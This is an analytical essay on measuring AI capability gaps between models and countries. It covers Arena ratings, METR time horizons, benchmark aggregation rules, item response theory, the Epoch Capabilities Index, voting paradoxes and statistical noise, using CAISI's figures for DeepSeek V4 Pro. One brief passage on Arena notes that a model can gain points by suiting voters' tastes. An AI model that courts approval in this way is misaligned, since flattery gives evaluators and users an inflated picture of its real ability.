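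Other publications have nevertheless repeated these percentages. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023, but the first figure is a share of an Arena rating and the earlier ones are differences in test scores. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article against cutting safety rules to win a race with China, argues that technological leads don't last and cites a fall in the gap "from nine to two percent in thirteen months". These look like Stanford HAI's Arena percentages for January 2024 and February 2025. At any rating within the range of Stanford's chart, a 9% lead meant winning about two-thirds of comparisons, and the later lead meant winning 53%. Abiri is right that the gap on Arena shrank a great deal, but a reader could easily take "two percent" to mean that Chinese models were 98% as capable.

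A win rate also doesn't show where the wins come from. Opus could reach 55.6% by writing slightly more pleasant replies to everything, or by winning every time on one request in nine, perhaps the hardest ones, and half the time on the rest. The second kind of lead would matter much more to somebody who mostly has hard requests. And since voters pick the reply they prefer, a model can gain points by suiting their tastes. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

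### Length of task

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, and models are usually several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

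METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. To measure task length, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it uses estimates instead. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length.

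The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes. In simplified form, the log-odds of success are

log-odds = a × (log h − log t)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If two models have the same a, doubling h raises the log-odds by the same amount on every task, whether the horizon goes from five minutes to ten or from four hours to eight.

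A ratio suits time horizons better than a difference. Suppose a leader's horizon is always twice a follower's. When the horizons are ten minutes and five, the gap is five minutes. When they reach eight hours and four, the gap is four hours, 48 times as large, even though the ratio has not changed. Time also has a true zero, unlike an Arena rating, so the ratio of two horizons is meaningful.

Even so, increases by the same ratio can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, and that difficulty rose fairly steadily outside this range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes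 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A follower with a 3-minute horizon could be close to catching a leader with a 30-minute horizon.

The ratio also depends on the reliability required. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) gives time horizons at 50% reliability of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 2.5. At 80% reliability, the ratio was about 1.4. Someone who needs dependable work would therefore see a much smaller improvement than the 50% ratio suggests.

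A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Two models with the same horizon could therefore succeed on different tasks. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically, and METR warns that horizons vary greatly between fields.

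Time horizons have no maximum in principle, but measurements of them can still saturate because the supply of long tasks runs out. METR cautioned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

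### Does capability have a natural scale?

All these units describe performance on some set of tasks or comparisons, but people who ask whether one country is far ahead usually want to know about capability itself. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, one can't say how large a gap is or whether it has grown.

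Lewis argues that a score has to track the skill the test is meant to measure, and that skill has to track what people care about. These connections can be loose and still support a ranking. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics. But concluding that the first is 50% better would be absurd, because both connections would have to be almost exact.

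A system's usefulness can also change at a different rate from its score, so the same ten-point gain could add almost all of its value or almost none. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be as useless as one that is right 90% of the time, with nearly all the value coming from the last fraction of a percent. In scientific discovery, even a small success rate could be transformative, and later gains might add less.

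*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post by Lizka Vaintrob, makes a similar case with FrontierMath, a collection of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means that a model has solved 60 more problems. It might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score rises by the same amount in either case. By choosing the problems, the test's creators decided how much each skill would count, perhaps without meaning to.

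Vaintrob and Lewis disagree about time horizons. Vaintrob is more comfortable with measures that estimate something in the real world, and includes horizons among them. Lewis replies that human time may be a distorted measure, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder. If so, exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady growth in ability. He adds that taking hours literally would have the odd consequence of making the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 a larger advance than all previous progress in AI, since it added 426 minutes to a horizon of 293 minutes. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points in the plain score, so exponential growth in hours appears as fairly steady growth in points.

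This is a strong objection to statements such as "the gap in capability has halved", but a weaker one to measuring gaps at all. Lewis accepts that the order of systems mostly holds, and that people can often rank differences roughly by size. He compares this with democracy, which also has no natural unit, yet the difference between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. He also allows that AI might one day get a proper scale, as temperature did after long work on thermometers and theory. In his view, scales fitted to many benchmarks don't yet provide one, because their intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions.

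The order of two models can change with the difficulty of the problems. Vaintrob describes one model that solves about 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest tier, and another that solves 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest tier. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to show this pattern at the time. Which model is better at mathematics depends on which problems someone needs to solve.

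A difference in score is clearer when tied to a stated use, which determines the unit to count. Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions in their own units, such as security incidents or money. A firm that processes 10,000 invoices a month and corrects every mistake by hand should count errors. Switching from a model with 98% accuracy to one with 99.3% would cut its corrections from 200 a month to about 70. For an attacker who can retry automatically and tell when an attempt has worked, the relevant count is successes. Raising the success rate from 2% to 6% would cut the average number of attempts per success from 50 to about 17. Both changes roughly triple the odds of success, but their value is worked out differently. The firm can calculate the wages saved by making 130 fewer corrections, while the value of 33 fewer attempts depends on what each attempt costs and how soon a defender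 would notice.

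## Combining several benchmarks into one result

An evaluation with nine tests produces nine gaps, so reaching a single verdict requires a rule for combining them. Different rules give very different answers when applied to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. The table compares V4 Pro with two closed American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
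|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32%* | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
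| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |

The asterisk marks the score that CAISI imputed from a subset of the test's 285 hacking challenges.

### Averages, counts and unanimity

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by a mean of 14.4 points across the nine tests. The median lead is only 6 points because it is unaffected by how large the three biggest leads are. Weighting the five domains equally, as CAISI prefers, raises the mean to 20.0 points. Cyber and abstract reasoning have one test each, so each of those tests gets a fifth of the total weight, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth.

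An alternative to averaging is to count the tests on which one system leads by a set margin. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 10 points or more on three of the nine tests, and by 5 or more on six. The gap is therefore material if the definition requires a lead of 10 points on average, but not if it requires that lead on most tests. The two rules also give different results for Opus 4.6, which is a closer match for V4 Pro.

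| Rule | GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lead | 14.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Median lead | 6 points | 1 point |
| Mean lead with equal weight for each domain | 20.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Tests with a lead of at least 10 points | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Tests with a lead of at least 5 points | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Tests with any lead | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Counting leads of at least 10 points makes the two American models look equally far ahead of V4 Pro, although GPT-5.5's three such leads are about twice the size of Opus's.

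The strictest choice is a unanimity rule, which requires the leader to be ahead on every test. GPT-5.5 fails this rule even if any lead counts, because it ties with V4 Pro at 96% on PUMaC 2024. Most suites contain a saturated test or two, so the result may depend more on those tests than on the models. A milder version requires the leader to be behind on no test and materially ahead on at least one. GPT-5.5 passes this version, but Opus 4.6 fails because it trails V4 Pro on four tests.

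The right rule depends partly on whether strength on one test can make up for weakness on another. Every average assumes that it can, which Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) question in *Vote'n'Rank*. The assumption is reasonable for a firm that wants one model for a mixture of work, but not for a network defender, because equal skill at competition mathematics does not offset a rival's 39-point lead in hacking. For the defender, a large gap on any relevant test should be enough to count as material.

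Aggregation rules also differ in how easily a developer can change the result by training on the tests. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer must train on to put a given model at the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training could raise the model to first place on a test without changing its other scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and results for 4,507 models, the median model would need training on 13 tasks if the leaderboard used the mean, and 12 if it used the median or a majority of tasks. It would need training on 22 if the leaderboard used the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against other models across the tasks.

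A system can erase a material gap with a much smaller improvement than it would need to reach first place. If V4 Pro had scored 41 points higher on CTF-Archive, a public benchmark, and the same on everything else, GPT-5.5's mean lead would have dropped below 10 points, while its median lead would have dropped only from 6 points to 5.

### Item response theory

CAISI's headline result comes from item response theory (IRT) rather than any of these rules. IRT is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together.

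1. Record whether each model got each question right, in a table with a row for every model and a column for every question.
2. Assume that model i has an ability θᵢ and question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model's chance of success is

   pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

3. Search for the abilities and difficulties that fit the recorded answers best, usually the ones that make those answers most probable. CAISI weights the answers so that each domain counts equally, as does each benchmark within a domain.
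4. Convert the abilities to a convenient scale.

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Arena uses the same formula for chatbots, with opponents in place of questions. A question counts as hard if capable models tend to miss it, and a model counts as capable if it answers hard questions correctly, so a computer has to adjust the difficulties and abilities together until they agree.

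CAISI fitted this model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, including older tests that are not in the table. GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and V4 Pro at 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

In July, CAISI described the scale slightly differently, with 400 points multiplying the odds by ten, which makes the factor about 14. The two descriptions agree if "triple" was rounded from the square root of ten (3.16).

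If GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12.5 times V4 Pro's, it should solve 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance, and 58% of those on which V4 Pro has a 10% chance. The scores in the table look much closer than that. Even on CTF-Archive, where the lead is largest, GPT-5.5's odds are only about five times V4 Pro's.

A benchmark score averages over easy and hard tasks, so odds calculated from two systems' scores can understate the gap between them on each task. Suppose V4 Pro has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks in a benchmark and a 10% chance on the other half, for a score of 50%. Multiplying its odds of success by 12.5 on every task raises those chances to 99% and 58%, for a score of 79%. The odds calculated from the two scores differ by a factor of only 3.7.

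This also helps to explain why Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by only 4.8 points on average but by 199 on CAISI's scale, which means three times the odds of a correct answer. Weighting the domains equally raises the average lead to 7.7 points. Having many easy questions in a suite can also shrink the average lead, because tripling the odds adds only about a point near the top of a test. CAISI's assessments don't include the individual answers, so readers cannot check how much each effect contributes. Opus has a material lead over V4 Pro if the threshold is double the odds, but not if it is an average lead of 10 points.

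CAISI's model is the simplest kind of IRT, which assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. If two models take the same questions, the one with the higher weighted score always gets the higher ability estimate, whichever questions it answered correctly. The method can therefore change the size of the gaps between models but not their order. More elaborate versions also estimate each question's "discrimination", meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. *Position* (2025), which argues for an explicit theory of capability, explains that in these versions two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates because they missed different questions.

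IRT may also be less dependable for AI than for exams, because AI evaluations have far fewer test takers and far more questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. Some classical methods of fitting an IRT model became impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that remained practical sometimes ranked AI models unreliably when there were few of them or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. CAISI's 35 AI models are few compared with the number of people who take a typical exam, although a simple IRT model with one number per question needs less data than a complex one.

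### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links different tests

A plain average works only if all the models take the same tests, and they rarely do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the scores that a full table would hold. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

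score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α is how quickly scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores go from near zero to near perfect over a narrow range of capability. The formula closely resembles CAISI's, but it treats a whole benchmark as a single item, because only total scores are published for many benchmarks.

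A small example shows how the method compares models that took different tests. Model P scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one. Model Q scores 73% on the medium test and 27% on a hard one. Suppose all three tests have a slope of 1.

- P scores 50% on the medium test, so P's capability equals that test's difficulty.
- Q scores 73% on the medium test, so Q's capability is one unit above P's.
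- Q scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above Q's capability and two above P's.

P would therefore be expected to score about 12% on the hard test, although nobody ran P on it. The comparison depends entirely on the medium test. If Q's developer had used better agent software on that test than P's did, the method would count the advantage as capability and carry it over to the hard test. This is a real risk because Epoch AI collects some of its scores from outside sources that test different models in different ways. With many overlapping tests, a single bad score matters less. In practice, a computer also estimates the slopes, choosing all the numbers to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

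Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the data equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI noted that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that still held in early 2026, closed models' 8-point lead over open-weight models corresponded to a time horizon about three times as long.

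### Can one number describe a model?

CAISI's model and the ECI both assume that each AI system has a single underlying ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and adopt it for simplicity, so the important question is how much it distorts the results.

There is good evidence that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 across categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks and 39 models, and likened them to the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores.

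The single number also predicts results fairly well. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

But much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Eighteen-year-olds beat five-year-olds at both reading and the long jump, so the two skills would correlate strongly across a whole school even if they were unrelated among students of the same age. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmarks whose results span many years. A capability gap usually concerns models released within a few months of each other, and a high correlation across six years is weak evidence that benchmarks agree about those models.

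Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* shows differences between contemporary models more clearly. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The main component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark shown a positive weight, as a general ability would. A weaker component, only borderline significant, separated models good at agent tasks but worse at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models at one end were all Anthropic's, and the five at the other were all OpenAI's.

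*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-Bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores across 34 models. But the five best coding models differed by at most 1.3 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by up to 9.1 on GPQA Diamond. The relationship also varied by company. An extra point on SWE-Bench Verified was associated with an extra 1.15 points on GPQA Diamond for Google's models and 0.23 for DeepSeek's, though the paper covered only a handful of models from each.

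CAISI's own scores fit the assumption well in one comparison and less well in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on CAISI's scale, close to V4 Pro's 800, and the two have similar profiles. On all eight tests for which CAISI gives both scores, V4 Pro either tied with GPT-5.4 mini or beat it by at most seven points. One of the ties involves V4 Pro's imputed score, so that match is partly a result of the imputation. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points on that scale, so under the assumption it should be ahead on every test, but it trails by one to five points on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. Such small differences could be chance, though they match the profile that Epoch AI found for Claude models.

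Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one real ability underlies all the tests, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in improving them all at once because customers want them all. Existing scores would look much the same either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about an untested skill. A model that is 10 points behind on the index is probably behind on the new skill too if the world is deep, but if it is contingent, the model may be level or very far behind, depending on what its developer worked on. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

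### Majority rules and voting paradoxes

If a single ability determined all the scores, every test would rank the models in the same order, apart from chance, and a majority vote among the tests would give a consistent ranking. When models have different strengths, a majority vote can contradict itself. With three models and three tests, for example, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each on two of the three tests.

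| Model | Coding | Science | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Y | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Z | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Three models, X, Y and Z, each average 70% across three tests: coding, science and hacking. X beats Y on coding and hacking, Y beats Z on coding and science, and Z beats X on science and hacking, each time by at least 10 points. Under the rule "10 points on most tests", X is therefore materially ahead of Y, Y of Z, and Z of X.

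The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785, and it occurs with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 on formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and answer length. A majority of the three measures favoured GPT-4 over Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 over GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 over GPT-4. The paper found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

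Comparisons of capability alone seem much less prone to cycles. Gordienko and colleagues found that the majority ranking was consistent in every case when they used three measures of accuracy, and in 81% of cases when they used one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. However, their accuracy measures were close variants of each other, so tests of different skills may produce more cycles. CAISI's table has no cycles among its three models, since GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.6 on all nine tests and V4 Pro on eight, and Opus 4.6 beats V4 Pro on five.

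Switching to another voting rule brings other problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. It covers any rule that uses only each test's ranking of the models and combines those into one overall ranking. With at least three models and three tests, such a rule cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

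- No single test dictates the overall order.
- If every test puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on which other models took part.
- The rule works for every possible pattern of results.

A majority vote fails because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The mean win rate avoids cycles but breaks the condition that other models must not affect how two models rank against each other. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models take nine tests, and two of them tie for first place, each winning 10 of its 18 comparisons. Adding a fourth model doesn't change how any test ranks the original three, but one of the tied models now wins 19 of its 27 comparisons and the other wins 16. *Beyond Arrow* shows the same problem with a rule that averages ranks. Adding the older Llama 2 to a comparison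 of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from two places above GPT-3.5 to one place below it.

A cycle needs at least three models, so Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 by majority. But a claim about countries, or about open and closed models, usually starts with picking the best model on each side from a long list, and voting paradoxes can affect that choice.

The theorem doesn't apply to averages of raw scores, because they use the size of each difference as well as the order. But they treat a point on one test as worth a point on any other. If the tests are rescaled to make them comparable, the order of two models can again depend on how other models score. This can happen with SemiAnalysis's average, which counts the best result on each test as 100. Suppose model A scores 50% and 60% on two tests, model B scores 40% and 72%, and the best results so far are 50% and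 100%. After rescaling, A averages 80 and B averages 76. If a new model then scores 100% on the first test, A falls to 55 and B to 56, which puts B ahead although neither model has changed.

Zhang and Hardt measured this kind of instability in eighteen test suites. The more the tests in a suite disagreed about which models were best, the more an irrelevant change could alter the final ranking. This is a problem for general claims about capability, which naturally call for a broad suite of varied tests. Changing the voting rule can also alter the ranking a great deal. When Rofin and colleagues tried several rules on GLUE, an older suite of language tests with 30 entrants, the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places.

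### Overlapping tests, missing scores and uneven profiles

Averaging scores from similar tests can count the same skill more than once. Three of CAISI's nine tests are sets of competition mathematics problems on which GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro are nearly equal. With only one of the three included, GPT-5.5's mean lead would have been about 18 points instead of 14.4. Weighting domains equally solves this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as a domain. If software engineering and cyber formed one domain, for example, their three tests would together get a quarter of the weight instead of two-fifths.

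Statistical indices don't remove the problem either. Ho and colleagues note that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method. IRT generally assumes that, once a model's ability is known, its answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in results for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. If ten questions depend on the same trick, a model that has learned the trick gets credit ten times, and the estimate of its ability looks more precise than it is.

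Missing scores can reverse a ranking. CAISI's table has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini, whose other eight scores average 72.8%. V4 Pro has scores for all nine tests, which average 72.1%. Averaging all available scores therefore ranks GPT-5.4 mini higher, although V4 Pro scored at least as high on each of the eight shared tests and averages 75.4% on them. A fair comparison would either use only the shared tests or estimate the missing score.

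A combined estimate is only as reliable as the benchmark results used to produce it. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores before it gives a model an ECI value. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than those for the other models. The margin reflects the small number of tasks, but it probably doesn't cover the chance that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at writing exploits compared with other kinds of hacking.

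A single figure can also hide important differences in a model's abilities across fields. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall but similar to the newer Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. A definition meant for one use should start with the index for that use.

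When models have uneven profiles, the measured gap also depends on whether the frontier is defined as the best single model or the best score on each test. In CAISI's July results, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the highest average and led GLM-5.2 by a mean of 13.9 points. Taking the best American score on each test raises the lead to 15.2 points, but those scores come from two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The larger figure could suit a buyer who sends each job to whichever model does it best, while the smaller one suits a comparison of what two developers can build.

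### Revised indices and separate eras

Benchmarks become less useful over time, so an index that lasts more than a year or two needs new ones. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras and uses a separate set of benchmarks for each. The early set includes grade-school mathematics and single-function programming problems, while the current set tests agents on long tasks such as software engineering and web research.

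This keeps saturated tests out of the comparison, but it leaves no common scale between eras. The best open model trailed by 35.8 points at the start of the first era and by 12.1 at the start of the next. The two eras used different tests and different models to define a score of 100, so these figures don't show that the initial gap in capability shrank by two-thirds. The ECI can be compared across eras because it links old tests to new ones, but it assumes that they all measure the same ability.

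Choosing benchmarks for each era also takes judgement. SemiAnalysis says that most experts date the current era from Claude Opus 4.5 because of its reliability, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the tests SemiAnalysis chose. Kimi K3 also scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on those tests, but SemiAnalysis's staff prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute part of that preference to Anthropic's better products, which suggests that buyers also care about product quality, which a composite score for models alone would miss.

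A different weakness of an index that adds tests continuously is that its past values can change. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can slightly shift the scores of others. Epoch AI may also revise the anchors. An analyst who subtracts a score saved in March from one published in October could mistake part of the revision for a change in the gap.

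CAISI's overall scale also changed, from 16 benchmarks in May to 15 in July, when ARC-AGI-2 was no longer among the listed tests. Individual scores can change too. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the assessment of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference.

Such revisions can change whether a gap counts as material. Removing ARC-AGI-2 reduces GPT-5.5's mean lead over V4 Pro, with equal domain weights, from 20.0 points to 16.8. If the threshold were 18 points, the gap would no longer be material, even though neither model had changed. A definition that relies on an index should therefore specify the version and use scores from the same fit for both sides.

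## Telling a real difference from noise

One model can also outscore another without being better, because every benchmark score depends partly on chance. Different questions might have produced a different score, and most models would answer some of the same questions differently on a second try. Any threshold for a material gap therefore has to be larger than the gaps that chance often produces. If those gaps are often 3 points on a given test, a 3-point threshold will often indicate a lead where none exists.

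### The error in a score and in a difference

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured result and the one that endless testing would give. For a model that gets a share p of n independent questions right,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the result.

Suppose one model solves 81% of 500 tasks and another solves 74%, the scores that CAISI gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified. (The rest of this example is invented.) Their standard errors are 1.75 and 1.96 points. If each model had faced its own set of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

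√(1.75² + 1.96²) = 2.6 points

and the 95% interval around the 7-point lead would run from 1.8 to 12.2.

But both models faced the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores and left the difference much the same. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking at the tasks on which the models disagree. Suppose both models solved 350 tasks, neither solved 75, only the first solved 55 and only the second solved 20. The lead is still 35 tasks, or 7 points, but its standard error is now

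√((55 + 20)/500 − (35/500)²) / √500 = 1.7 points

and the interval narrows to between 3.7 and 10.3. The evaluator gets this precision without running anything more.

These statistical methods are not new, but AI evaluators were late to adopt them. When *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended standard errors and paired comparisons, most published scores on question-and-answer tests had no error bars. A paired comparison requires both models' results on every question, but readers often have only the two overall percentages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for that case, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the paired error of the difference is about as large as the error of one model's score. In this example, the rule gives 1.8 to 2.0 points, close to the true value of 1.7.

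### The smallest detectable difference

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The smallest detectable difference is the true gap that would produce a significant result in 80% of tests. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% threshold and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the same multiple. In the example, the smallest detectable difference is 7.4 points without pairing and 4.8 points with it.

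For a test the size of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, Miller calculates a smallest detectable difference of 13.2 points if each model answers each question once and 7.5 if each answers ten times. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would reduce it only to about 6.6. These figures assume questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, but leading models now get nearly all of GPQA Diamond right, which reduces the noise. In the most favourable case for a single run, the leader correctly answers every question the follower does, plus six more. That gives a 3-point lead with a standard error of 1.2 points, but the smallest detectable difference is still 3.4 points. GPQA Diamond therefore has too few questions to support a 3-point threshold.

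Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference between two systems takes about 969 questions if the evaluator averages enough answers to each question to eliminate random variation in the answers. With only one answer per question from each system, it takes about 3,900 questions.

### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

Averaging over repeated runs of a test reduces the noise from randomness in a model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Pairing, which compares two models' results question by question, removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. Wang shows the effect of both methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. At around 50% accuracy, two models' scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different if the evaluator runs each model once and doesn't use pairing. Either pairing or averaging lowers this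 threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A model's answers vary a lot between runs when it works as an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on SWE-Bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs identical, and runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens, then worded the next step slightly differently and searched different parts of the code. One run finished the task, while the other put its change in the wrong place.

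Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at the median level of variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. A lead of 2 or 3 points from single runs may therefore be luck. These estimates cover only the variation in an agent's answers from run to run, so nine runs would show which agent is better at those 500 tasks, but not necessarily at similar ones.

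Recent US guidance from NIST makes the same distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions on the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all questions like them. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also recommends considering statistical models that estimate question difficulty, much as IRT does, because they can narrow the intervals, though they require more assumptions. NIST's wider guidance on running and reporting benchmarks was still a draft in January 2026, when *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments.

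A claim that one country or company is ahead is almost always about generalized accuracy, because policy depends on how systems perform beyond the 198 questions tested. Such a claim therefore needs the wider interval.

### Related questions and very small tests

The simple formula for the standard error assumes that each question provides independent evidence, which isn't true when several questions share a passage. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Using real DROP results, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, about three times the 0.44 points given by the simple formula.

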